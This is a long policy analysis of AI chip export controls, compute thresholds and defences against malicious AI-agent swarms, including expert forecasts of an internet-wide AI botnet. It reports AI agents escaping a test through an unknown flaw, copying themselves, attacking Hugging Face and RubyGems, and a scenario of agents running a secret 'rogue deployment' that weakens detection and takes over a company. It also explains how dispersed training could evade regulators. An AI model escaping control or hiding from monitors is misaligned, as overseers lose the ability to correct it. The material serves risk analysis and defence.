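On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Exporters need a licence for any chip above certain performance limits. Nvidia responded with slower chips for the Chinese market, such as the H800, and BIS tightened the limits a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply these chips to companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China, even if the chips go to another country. Some exporters came to doubt that this requirement still applied. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to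 D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

US policy has since moved toward both tighter and looser controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), it would also have put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 BIS made it easier to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than those Nvidia had designed for that market. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Among other conditions, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American customers, and the buyer must check who uses the chips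 remotely.

The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and narrows a gap that let Chinese companies rent abroad the chips they could not import. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. BIS lists cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses it wants to prevent, so the rule's aims cover some malicious agents.

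According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score on this measure is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and so scores 15,840. The threshold therefore equals

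12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s

758 H100s could run about 7,600 agents at once at ten agents per 80 GB GPU, the optimistic figure in the earlier hardware estimates, or about 1,500 at two per GPU. A hostile company could therefore rent enough chips for a large swarm without crossing the threshold, and the rule does not cover customers from most countries. Another gap is that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*.

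### Smuggled and rented chips

A licence controls the sale of a chip but gives BIS no way to track the chip afterwards. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the controls rely on assumptions they provide no way to verify: buyers use chips as they promised, nobody diverts them through a third country, and restricted customers do not get the same computing power from a cloud service or by pooling weaker chips.

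Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers used two methods. First, they counted almost 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips in court cases and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. Second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each seemed to sell, which gave about 700,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and the researchers allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

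Trade statistics also suggest smuggling, though it is hard to estimate the number of chips from them. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Nanos and colleagues, whose firm sells data on the chip industry, estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. They note that China reports receiving 75 times more in Taiwanese servers than Taiwan reports sending. Smuggling does not explain all of this gap, because China records the country of manufacture and Taiwan records the next destination. The category also includes ordinary servers. Prices are better evidence, since servers that passed through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than a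 server without AI chips would normally cost.

The grey market serves small buyers too. In 2024 journalists found more than 70 distributors, many handling only dozens of chips a month, and Chinese law does not forbid selling the chips within the country. A dozen H100s could run more than 100 agents, so a criminal group in China with enough money could probably equip itself despite the controls.

Renting chips was simpler than smuggling them, and it was generally legal until November. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Megaspeed, a Singapore-registered company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American officials suspect that some of the imported chips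 ended up in China, which Megaspeed denies. Nvidia at first could not find about 50,000 of the chips but later said it had identified substantially all of them.

The new rule may reduce renting, but it has been in force for only about two weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite a press report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

### The effect on Chinese AI

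China almost certainly has fewer chips than it would have without the controls. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, and their share had been falling. Smuggled chips add about three percentage points. China's own factories are far from filling the gap. Feith's *AI American Dream* cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2% as much AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States, though Feith advocates American dominance in AI.

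The effect on Chinese models is harder to see. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes higher costs and more uncertainty for Chinese developers, but DeepSeek still trained its best-known models, V3 and R1, on H800 chips that complied with the first controls. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that the best open models, many of them Chinese, were only about four months behind the leading closed ones. Nobody can observe how small that gap would be without the controls. Some critics think the controls have even helped China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article arguing that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use compute more efficiently. But Chinese companies had reason to look for efficient methods even without the controls, because those methods save money.

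A government swarm needs so few chips that even a severe national shortage would hardly limit it. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had nearly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones. At ten agents per chip, 10,000 agents would use 1,000 chips, or about 0.05% of the total, and a million agents would use about 5%.

China can probably run more agents than an estimate in H100-equivalents implies, because that unit measures operations per second, whereas the number of agents that fit on a chip depends mostly on memory. Nvidia's H20, another chip for the Chinese market, performs only about 15% as many operations per second as an H100 but has more memory, 96 GB against 80 GB. China imported nearly $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States began to require a licence for them in April 2025. Epoch AI counts these as 220,000 H100-equivalents, which implies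 roughly 1.5 million actual chips.

The controls would constrain an embargoed state more if it had few chips of its own. But one Chinese vendor told journalists about a single order for 2,000 chips, enough to run several thousand agents.

### Training thresholds

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarises the main legal thresholds for training compute. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to carry out safety evaluations and simulated attacks if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must disclose safety information and report incidents, may not make false statements about catastrophic risk, and face penalties of up to $1 million. New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. A US federal order requiring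 developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations lasted only from October 2023 to January 2025.

Models that attackers can run on their own hardware are mostly too small for these rules. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, a model with 27 billion weights reaches the EU threshold only after training on

10²⁵ / (6 × 27 × 10⁹) ≈ 62 trillion tokens

California's threshold is ten times as high as the European one. The Qwen model that copied itself from Canada to India in Palisade's experiment has 27 billion weights, so it probably falls below both. DeepSeek-V3 is larger but also falls below both, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations according to Rahman. Rahman also cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5, which would put it above the European threshold but below California's.

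A threshold could still help indirectly if a required test showed that a model was good at hacking and the developer then delayed or changed it. There is no public case of this happening with a swarm. The rules are better suited to a laboratory whose own agents misbehave, because they apply to the company running the agents. But the duty to report an incident begins only when the company learns of it. OpenAI did not connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

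### Training spread over many small sites

Regulators can enforce a training threshold only if they can find the training. A single large data centre is easy to find because of its size and electricity use. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated whether a developer could avoid attention by spreading the work over many small sites connected by ordinary internet lines.

Training normally requires chips to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. In the method that Rahman modelled, called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps. The sites then compress the changes they have made, send them to one another and average them. This needs far less communication but wastes some of the work, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. The useful compute is therefore

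useful compute = total compute × η

where η (eta) is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the number of sites grows.

The simulation sets difficult conditions for the developer. Each site has a connection of 100 megabits per second and at most 16 H100-equivalents, which keeps it within the strictest proposed registration limit. The largest public model in the comparison is Meta's Llama 3.1-405B.

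| Useful training compute | What it corresponds to | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | A proposed international ban | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | EU threshold | 34 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ | California threshold | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

At the EU threshold, spreading the work costs about three times as much as using one data centre. Efficiency (η) falls quickly for larger runs. It is only 0.15 in the Llama-scale run, so 85% of the computing is wasted. Small sites also cannot hold a model that large, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is ideal. Rahman estimates that the resulting model would be only as good as one from an ordinary run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of Llama's.

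#### Two years of training

The cost estimates assume that training lasts up to 740 days. That would make little sense today, because chips, methods and budgets are growing so fast that a run longer than about four and a half months would be overtaken by one that started later. Rahman chose the longer limit for a world in which a treaty has slowed progress. If the 625 sites ran for only six months, they would do about a quarter of the work, roughly 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is far above the proposed ban but slightly below the EU threshold. To do the same work in less time, a developer would need more sites and more money than the table shows.

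#### How regulators might find the sites

Monitoring the internet would probably not reveal such a network. Each site would send less than 40 megabits per second, which an average American connection can handle, and the operator could encrypt the data and vary the traffic pattern. Purchases and people are easier to trace, because the 625 sites would need 31,250 of Nvidia's older A100 chips and a large staff to install and maintain them, and any staff member could report the operation.

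Rahman rates rewards for whistleblowers as highly effective against private groups but weak against states. He rates a register of chips that can prove their location somewhat higher against states, though most chips already in use cannot do this. These ratings are his own judgements, since the simulation covers costs and efficiency but not the chance of getting caught. He also proposes counting a site's memory as well as its speed. Fifty A100s have about the same speed as 16 H100s but three times the memory, so evaders would prefer them. A limit on memory would raise the cost of reaching the EU threshold by about half.

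The estimates for large runs are also extrapolations. The biggest published model trained this way, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about an eightieth of Llama's total. It is fairly certain that a determined developer could pass 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations, but the cost of reaching 10²⁶ is much less certain.

#### Criminals and well-funded developers

The method could suit a state or a rich company that wants to build a forbidden model and can keep hundreds of employees quiet. Such developers have little reason to use it now, because existing laws let them train large models openly if they follow the rules.

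A criminal group has even less reason to train a model this way. The cheapest run in the table requires $1.6 million of hardware, about 320 times what the Cairn attacker spent on tokens. It would probably produce a worse model than those the group could download for free.

However, the small sites would suit a swarm much better than a training run. Agents do not need to average their weights, so spreading them across sites wastes very little computing. At ten agents per GPU, a site with 16 H100s could run 160 agents, and 63 such sites could run 10,000. Even the strictest proposed limit on unregistered hardware would therefore allow a large swarm if the operator could pay for about 1,000 GPUs.

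### Identity checks and account cut-offs

Cloud companies that rent out GPUs know who pays and how many chips each customer uses, but they usually do not inspect what the chips compute. Companies that host models, however, can read every request. Both can cut off a customer within minutes, while an export ban takes months or years to reduce the supply of chips.

The identity checks in the American rules mainly cover nationality and ownership. To get a licence for H200s, a seller must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places. The November rule requires data centres to find out whether people in the embargoed countries own or control their customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such checks the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power. The checks may well expose a Chinese company that rents thousands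 of chips through a subsidiary. But a criminal from another country who rents 50 GPUs under a plausible name gives the cloud company no reason for suspicion under these rules, and could do the same at 20 companies to get 1,000.

Cutting off accounts is the only one of these controls shown to have stopped active malicious agents. Anthropic's bans ended several of the campaigns described earlier, including the Chinese espionage operation of 2025. But closing that group's accounts took ten days. Bans therefore limit how long a campaign lasts, but may come too late for its first victims.

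An AI company can see one agent's requests as clearly as those of a thousand, so how small an operation it can detect depends on how carefully it monitors. It can't monitor attackers who switch to open models on their own hardware, as some have. But many users of open models buy access from a host, as the Cairn attacker did, and hosts could run the same checks as Anthropic.

A government can also order a cut-off, but in the one clear example, every user lost access. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a US government letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly identify which users were foreign, particularly those working legally in the United States, so it disabled the models for everyone. Disabling the models would stop every swarm that depended on them, but it would also cut off all the defenders using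 them. Better identity checks would let a company cut off fewer people.

Customer checks do not help when a laboratory's own agents misbehave, because there is no customer.

### The argument over compute as a lever

Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the best-known case for compute controls in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large clusters are visible, sellers can refuse to supply chips, regulators can count chips and operations, and only a few companies can make the most advanced hardware. Governments could use these features to learn who is building powerful models, steer resources and enforce rules. They also recommended leaving small-scale computing alone, so their argument does not depend on stopping someone with a gaming computer.

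In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker argued that the link between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform larger ones from a year or two before, and better data or more reasoning at inference can add abilities that training compute does not reflect. Puri later extended this argument to attacks, finding that consumer hardware is enough for several kinds of campaign. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defended thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, but agreed that compute alone is a poor measure of danger. A filter can be useful despite some mistakes, but a compute threshold still misses a small model that is good at hacking.

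Most of the advantages of controlling chips that Sastry and colleagues listed disappear for malicious swarms once a capable model is available for download. A GPU running two hacking agents looks much like one running two coding assistants, and a seller cannot take back chips already delivered. The concentrated supply of chips still limits how many new GPUs anyone can get.

Some defenders of compute controls therefore want to build the control into the chip. Under one proposal that Rahman describes, a chip would stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a licence. Governments could then disable smuggled chips, and perhaps chips in the hands of criminals. The scheme would be less effective against an intruder on a legitimate server, because the server's owner would keep renewing the licence. Most of the millions of GPUs already in data centres would also remain outside the system until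 they wore out.

### Delaying the open models that attackers download

Chip controls may affect attackers more by limiting the companies that train open models than by limiting the attackers' own hardware. If those companies have fewer chips, their next models may arrive later or be weaker, so criminals would have to wait longer for capable ones. The companies want restricted chips. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents indicating that Moonshot AI, which develops the open Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot AI disputes this.

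The length of the delay is unknown. The four-month gap between open and closed models roughly indicates how far behind open developers are, but the controls can explain only part of it. Training a good open model also does not require an enormous number of chips. In Rahman's simulation, 112 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, spread over seven sites, could match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 in about two years. One grey-market seller said companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time. A real developer would need more chips for experiments and would want to finish sooner, but controls would still have to be very tight to prevent a model of that size.

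A delay does not affect all attackers equally. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer that withholds a powerful model, and the reasoning carries over to a shortage of chips that holds up an open release. An attacker or defender who cannot get the model looks for a substitute, by stealing one, buying access through an intermediary or waiting for a competitor's release. The chance of having found one after t years is

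P = 1 − e^(−λt)

where λ (lambda) is the rate at which that group finds substitutes. Commey's starting values are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have an equivalent model. The values are assumptions, but they show how withholding a model can leave defenders behind the attackers it was meant to stop. Commey also finds that this alone does not settle whether a developer should release a model, because release gives most to casual attackers, whose rate of finding substitutes is close to zero.

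This affects lone criminals more than states, the reverse of the usual pattern for chip controls. A lone criminal needs almost no chips, so the controls barely affect them directly, but they have few ways to get a strong model other than waiting for someone to publish one. A state can steal a model or train its own. Defenders without access to the best closed models also have to wait, and some of them need open ones, as Hugging Face did after the attack in July.

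Controls can also give developers who are short of chips more reason to make small, efficient models. These models suit attackers best because they fit on a single stolen or second-hand GPU. The size of this effect is uncertain because developers want models that are cheaper to run even when chips are plentiful.

Chip rules cannot recall model weights that are already public, so Commey's model gives open release a separate cost. The rules' indirect effect can therefore only slow the arrival of better AI models.

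### How the controls compare for four users

The entries in this table are judgements based on the evidence and calculations above, because nobody has measured how these controls affect malicious swarms.

| Control | Lone criminal | Criminal group | State | Laboratory whose own agents misbehave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Almost no effect; a few agents need very little hardware | Raise the price of thousands of GPUs in embargoed countries | Slow a state with few chips; China already has enough for very large swarms | No effect on an American laboratory |
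| Limits on remote access | No effect | No effect on small rentals or on groups from most countries | Hinder large rentals by companies from embargoed countries | No effect |
| Training thresholds | No effect on someone who downloads a model | No effect, for the same reason | Little effect on a secret government project | Cover the company and can require tests and incident reports, but do not stop agents during a test |
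| Identity checks by cloud companies | Weak, because small rentals look ordinary | May expose one large rental; weak against split orders and stolen accounts | Weak against well-prepared front companies | No effect, because the laboratory is a lawful user |
| Monitoring and cut-offs by model companies | Strong on a hosted model; none on the criminal's own hardware | Strong on a hosted model, but slower against stolen keys | Strong until the state switches to its own models | Works if the laboratory monitors its own agents and acts on warnings |
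| Fewer chips for developers of open models | Delays access to stronger models | Delays access, unless the group can steal or buy it | Little delay | No effect |

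## Expert forecasts of an internet-wide AI botnet

The importance of controls on computing depends on how large and long-lasting malicious swarms become. The most widely discussed forecast is in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay Anthropic's chief executive published on September 12, 2026 (Amodei, 2026).

### What Amodei predicted

Amodei wrote that in 6 to 12 months a swarm more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face, but similarly misaligned, "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He thought it might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and more later if AI grew more powerful without the necessary safeguards. He called this a worry and gave no probability. The forecast is about what a swarm could do, so it could be correct even if no swarm tried.

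He gave two reasons for concern. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which he saw a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. He accepted that the damage had been minimal, but argued that the same behaviour from more capable AI systems could have been catastrophic.

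The investigation supports only part of that description. Some agents did sacrifice their own tasks, but others interfered with their peers' work.

Amodei proposed three steps to slow the improvement of AI models. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, largely agreed and promised to do the same, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026).

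### How security specialists replied

Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be expensive and nearly impossible, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Dhamani also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and objected that people who predict one do not explain how it would come about. Sabin found few specifics in Amodei's account.

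In the Associated Press story *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called a takeover "completely unrealistic", mainly because today's smartest models need huge data centres. He said he would find the fear more realistic if there were evidence that such a model could copy itself to other systems. The Palisade and Toronto experiments had already shown smaller open models doing this in laboratories. His objection is therefore strong against a swarm that carries a leading model with it, but weaker against one that uses a less capable model.

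Two other specialists in Ortutay's story disputed what the Hugging Face attack showed. Vishal Misra of Columbia University said that the agents communicated because their training had rewarded it, and that the test's security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne blamed negligence rather than an exceptionally capable AI. If they are right, better security could prevent a repeat, but a swarm that escapes because of negligence can do just as much damage.

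Other specialists thought that agents could do great damage without taking over the internet. As mentioned in the discussion of hardware, Rahul Madduluri estimated that compromising just a few software companies could cause many billions of dollars in damage. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti told Sabin that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption. Neither statement conflicts with Dhamani's, because an attacker can do serious damage while controlling a tiny part of the internet.

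### Forecasts from investigators and researchers

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, published a forecast two weeks before Amodei's. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) expected that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, leading agents would probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment," a group of agents that keeps running secretly inside an AI company. In her scenario, the agents bring newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to detect them. Meanwhile, the company hands more of its work to AI, until the group controls the company.

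Such a swarm would differ from an internet-wide botnet in that it would not need to capture GPUs, because the company would unknowingly supply them. Cotra also wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, but this figure describes how far the agents' behaviour had come and is not a probability.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on September 30. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that if companies automated AI research, they would have swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He put the chance of that automation at about 50% by the end of 2028, more than a year after Amodei's forecast period ends. At the same hearing, the president of METR, the evaluator that published the Hugging Face investigation, argued that policymakers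 need reliable information about what people have observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

These are individual judgements, whereas in a survey or structured forecast many people would estimate the probability of the same precisely defined event. One possible question is whether, by September 12, 2027, AI agents will control ten million computers without their owners' consent and still control them 30 days after the first attempt to remove the agents. Amodei's phrase "the entire internet" includes no such number, so people could agree on what happened and still disagree about whether he was right.

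### Five premises behind the forecast

A lasting, internet-wide botnet run by agents requires at least five things, and the evidence for them varies.

| Premise | Laboratory support | Field support |
|---|---|---|
| Agents find enough weaknesses in different systems | Strong, on deliberately vulnerable targets | Moderate; many successful attacks, mostly through familiar weaknesses |
| They obtain enough compute | Partial; agents have installed models on GPU machines they broke into | Stolen accounts are common; no known large swarm on captured GPUs |
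| They stay coordinated | Mixed; teams often gain little over separate agents | Strong for several days; untested over months |
| They survive removal | Limited; one accidental reinfection | Strong for ordinary botnets, mixed for agents |
| They have a reason, or someone gives the order | Mixed on whether agents copy themselves unprompted | Strong for human orders; none for agents seeking a lasting botnet themselves |

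#### Weaknesses in different systems

The Toronto worm took control of 70% of a mixed network, while the attacker who used Cairn broke into only about one website in twelve. But a botnet can grow very large even if most attacks fail. If the world has at least 200 million insecure devices, the three million in the botnets that governments disrupted in March were at most about 1.5% of them.

Agents can also exploit unpublished flaws. Franzen reports that OpenAI's models escaped their test through a previously unknown vulnerability. Ortutay writes that schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to patch their software and build defences. This premise is therefore plausible for a very large botnet, but unsupported if "the entire internet" includes well-defended systems everywhere.

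#### Compute and survival

A persistent botnet run by large numbers of agents needs plentiful compute and must be hard to shut down. Agents on a company's servers can have plenty of compute, and agents that carry an open model are harder to shut down, but no experiment or known attack has yet combined these advantages at scale.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks, told Ortutay how agents might get around this. They could get computing power from an outside provider, either by paying for it or by secretly using someone else's account. The company that built the model could not then stop them by switching off its own servers. But agents running on a closed model would first have to copy its weights to the new provider, which could still close the account. The agents would probably need many providers, as well as a source of money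 if they did not steal the service.

If a few agents instead directed an ordinary botnet of cameras, the botnet could survive attempts to remove it, much as KimWolf did. However, it would adapt to new defences only while some agents were still working or after someone restarted them.

The agents at Hugging Face were not very resilient when they lost access. Wijk and colleagues describe one that received a server error, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another found that its credential no longer worked and considered telling the message board. Their behavior is weak evidence of how a criminal's swarm would react, because they were trying to finish a test, not defend a botnet, and most of their coordinators had already stopped.

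#### Coordination

This premise has the best direct evidence from agents of the five, because the attack on Hugging Face continued after its main coordinators stopped. An internet-wide botnet would have to last much longer, while defenders sent it false messages and blocked its channels. But it might not need such complex coordination, since the Toronto worm spread with much simpler cooperation.

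#### Motive or orders

People already tell agents to attack strangers, and criminals have long built botnets for money. Aguirre cited ransomware and geopolitical conflict as reasons to attack critical infrastructure. Taking over the whole internet is a much odder goal, since most criminals need it to keep working to make money from it. A state might want to be able to disrupt large parts of it, but would also risk harming itself.

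The case that agents would build such a botnet without orders is weaker. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had aims closely tied to their test. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. Amodei's forecast assumes a similar level of misalignment, but such agents would also need a task for which a vast botnet seemed useful.

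#### Combining the premises

Even if every premise is likely, they may not all hold together. Suppose that each has a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that all five hold is then

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

If each step had a 90% chance, the overall chance would be about 59%. These numbers are invented, but they show how modest disagreements about each step can lead to a large disagreement about the result. Better models could also change the result quickly by finding more weaknesses, using less compute and recovering faster from a takedown.

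### The entire internet or a few suppliers

The forecast is more plausible if attackers target a few widely used suppliers. In 2024, a faulty update from one cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. This was an accident, and the company already had permission to change the software on its customers' computers. An attacker who took over such an update system would not need to break into each customer's network, so the variety of networks that Dhamani described would offer less protection.

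Hugging Face also supplies many developers, but the agents that broke into it were looking for data. Spreading to its customers would be a further step. Franzen cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a widely used store of software packages, in May. Researchers linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages there. But the public can upload packages to RubyGems, and a malicious one harms only those who install it. Taking over a package that thousands of companies already use would be far more serious.

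One popular app can also connect many otherwise separate networks. Sabin cites a New York Times report that researchers at the company Calif used AI models to help build a worm for WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. The worm could hijack an account, read its private messages and spread to its contacts without anyone clicking anything. People led this work, so it doesn't show what agents would do by themselves.

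Damage on this scale would not require a persistent botnet. NotPetya, a worm, caused more than $10 billion in damage. Amodei's "hundreds of billions" would be roughly 20 times that or more, and no AI attack described so far has caused close to that much damage. The case for serious harm through a few suppliers is still much stronger than the case for control of the entire internet, because attacking a few suppliers needs less compute and may need only a short period of access.

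### What expert judgement can add

Heads of AI companies see unreleased models and internal incidents, so they may notice a new ability months before outsiders can test it. Amodei mentions similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. Security specialists know more about how organisations detect intruders and how quickly they recover. But nobody has observed an AI botnet anywhere near this size, so forecasters have no past rate from which to calculate its probability.

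Even well-informed people can misjudge new behaviour. Before the investigation, Cotra wrongly assumed that only a few agents were involved in the Hugging Face attack and that they wanted the answers to their tasks. Such mistakes are a reason to take surprising forecasts seriously, though they do not make any particular forecast correct.

Experts may also have a commercial interest in their forecasts. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for slower progress. Limits that apply to every company could help the leader stay ahead, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage". Frightening forecasts also make AI products sound powerful. But the warning could bring regulation that costs Anthropic money, and a commercial interest does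 not make the forecast false.

Employers' interests do not explain the specialists' disagreement very well. Security companies generally benefit from public concern about attacks, because they sell protection. Yet Dhamani and Notch, who both work for such companies, rejected the forecast, while Madduluri and Nelson took the danger more seriously. Guerrero-Saade sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council and still called the Hugging Face attack negligence. The specialists' reasons matter more than how many take each side, especially since journalists chose whom to quote.

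### Developments up to December 2026

Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months runs from March 12 to September 12, 2027, so it is too early to judge. Events since September have strengthened some of its premises. The NCSC has reported a marked rise in attacks by agents, and in October a malicious agent was searching for exposed models to hijack. Attackers are therefore finding more weaknesses and looking for unsupervised compute. No reported attack shows a large swarm surviving determined attempts to remove it.

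On November 30, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for a law on the most advanced AI, including risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast companies may use AI to improve AI. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the company also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new leading model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on November 30, so investors did not seem to expect the slowdown to hurt the company.

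These measures make the forecast harder to judge later. If no giant botnet has appeared by September 2027, the forecast may have been wrong, the precautions may have worked, or nobody may have tried to build one. Evidence for the forecast would be easier to interpret, and the clearest would be a swarm that lost many of its machines and accounts and then regained its size without human help, using a model that no company could switch off.

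## Defences for a world of many interacting agents

A swarm can regain its size after a takedown only if it recruits machines or agents faster than defenders remove them. In the spread equation, defenders can lower β (the infection rate) or N (the number that can catch the infection), or raise γ (the clean-up rate). An outbreak shrinks once β is below γ, so several imperfect defences can stop it together even if none could alone. In the earlier example, β was 0.5 and γ was 0.1. That outbreak would still grow if defenders only blocked half of all infections (0.25 against 0.1) or only cleaned machines in three days instead of ten (0.5 against 0.33). Doing both would end the outbreak, because β would then be below γ (0.25 against 0.33).

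| Defence | What it changes | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Lowers N, and also β if the worm searches at random | Stopped ordinary worms; proposed against AI worms |
| Network segmentation | Lowers β between groups of machines | Standard practice; proposed against AI worms |
| Sealed containers for agents' tools | Lowers β | Tested; stopped one prompt worm completely |
| Warnings and rules in agents' instructions | Lowers β | Tested, with conflicting results |
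| Limits on what agents may read, store and do | Lowers β | Tested on one agent program and in small samples |
| Agent identity and revocation | Mainly raises γ | Standards in preparation |
| Detection of coordinated accounts | Raises the rate of removal | Proposed |
| Seizure of control servers | Cuts off orders, and sometimes lowers β | Used against ordinary botnets, with mixed results |
| Closing exposed model servers and isolating GPUs | Reduces the swarm's compute | Ordinary security practice; effect on swarms unmeasured |

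### Protecting machines

A patch removes a machine from N, at least for the flaw it fixes. The software maker writes the patch, and the owner checks that it breaks nothing and then installs it, often slowly. In 2017, the worms WannaCry and NotPetya spread through a flaw for which a patch had existed for months.

Patching one flaw does less against an AI worm than against an ordinary one, because an AI worm can look for another way in. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations use AI to search their own networks for weaknesses first. They also call for software that automatically checks whether a reported flaw is real and whether a patch works, and for forecasts of how long patches will take, which owners could compare with the time a worm needs to spread. The Toronto worm reached half of its network in about five days, so a two-week wait for a patch would have been too long.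 Guan and colleagues expect worms to need less time as models become faster and cheaper. They also advise owners to run fewer programs on each machine, which leaves a worm less to attack. They did not test these measures against their worm.

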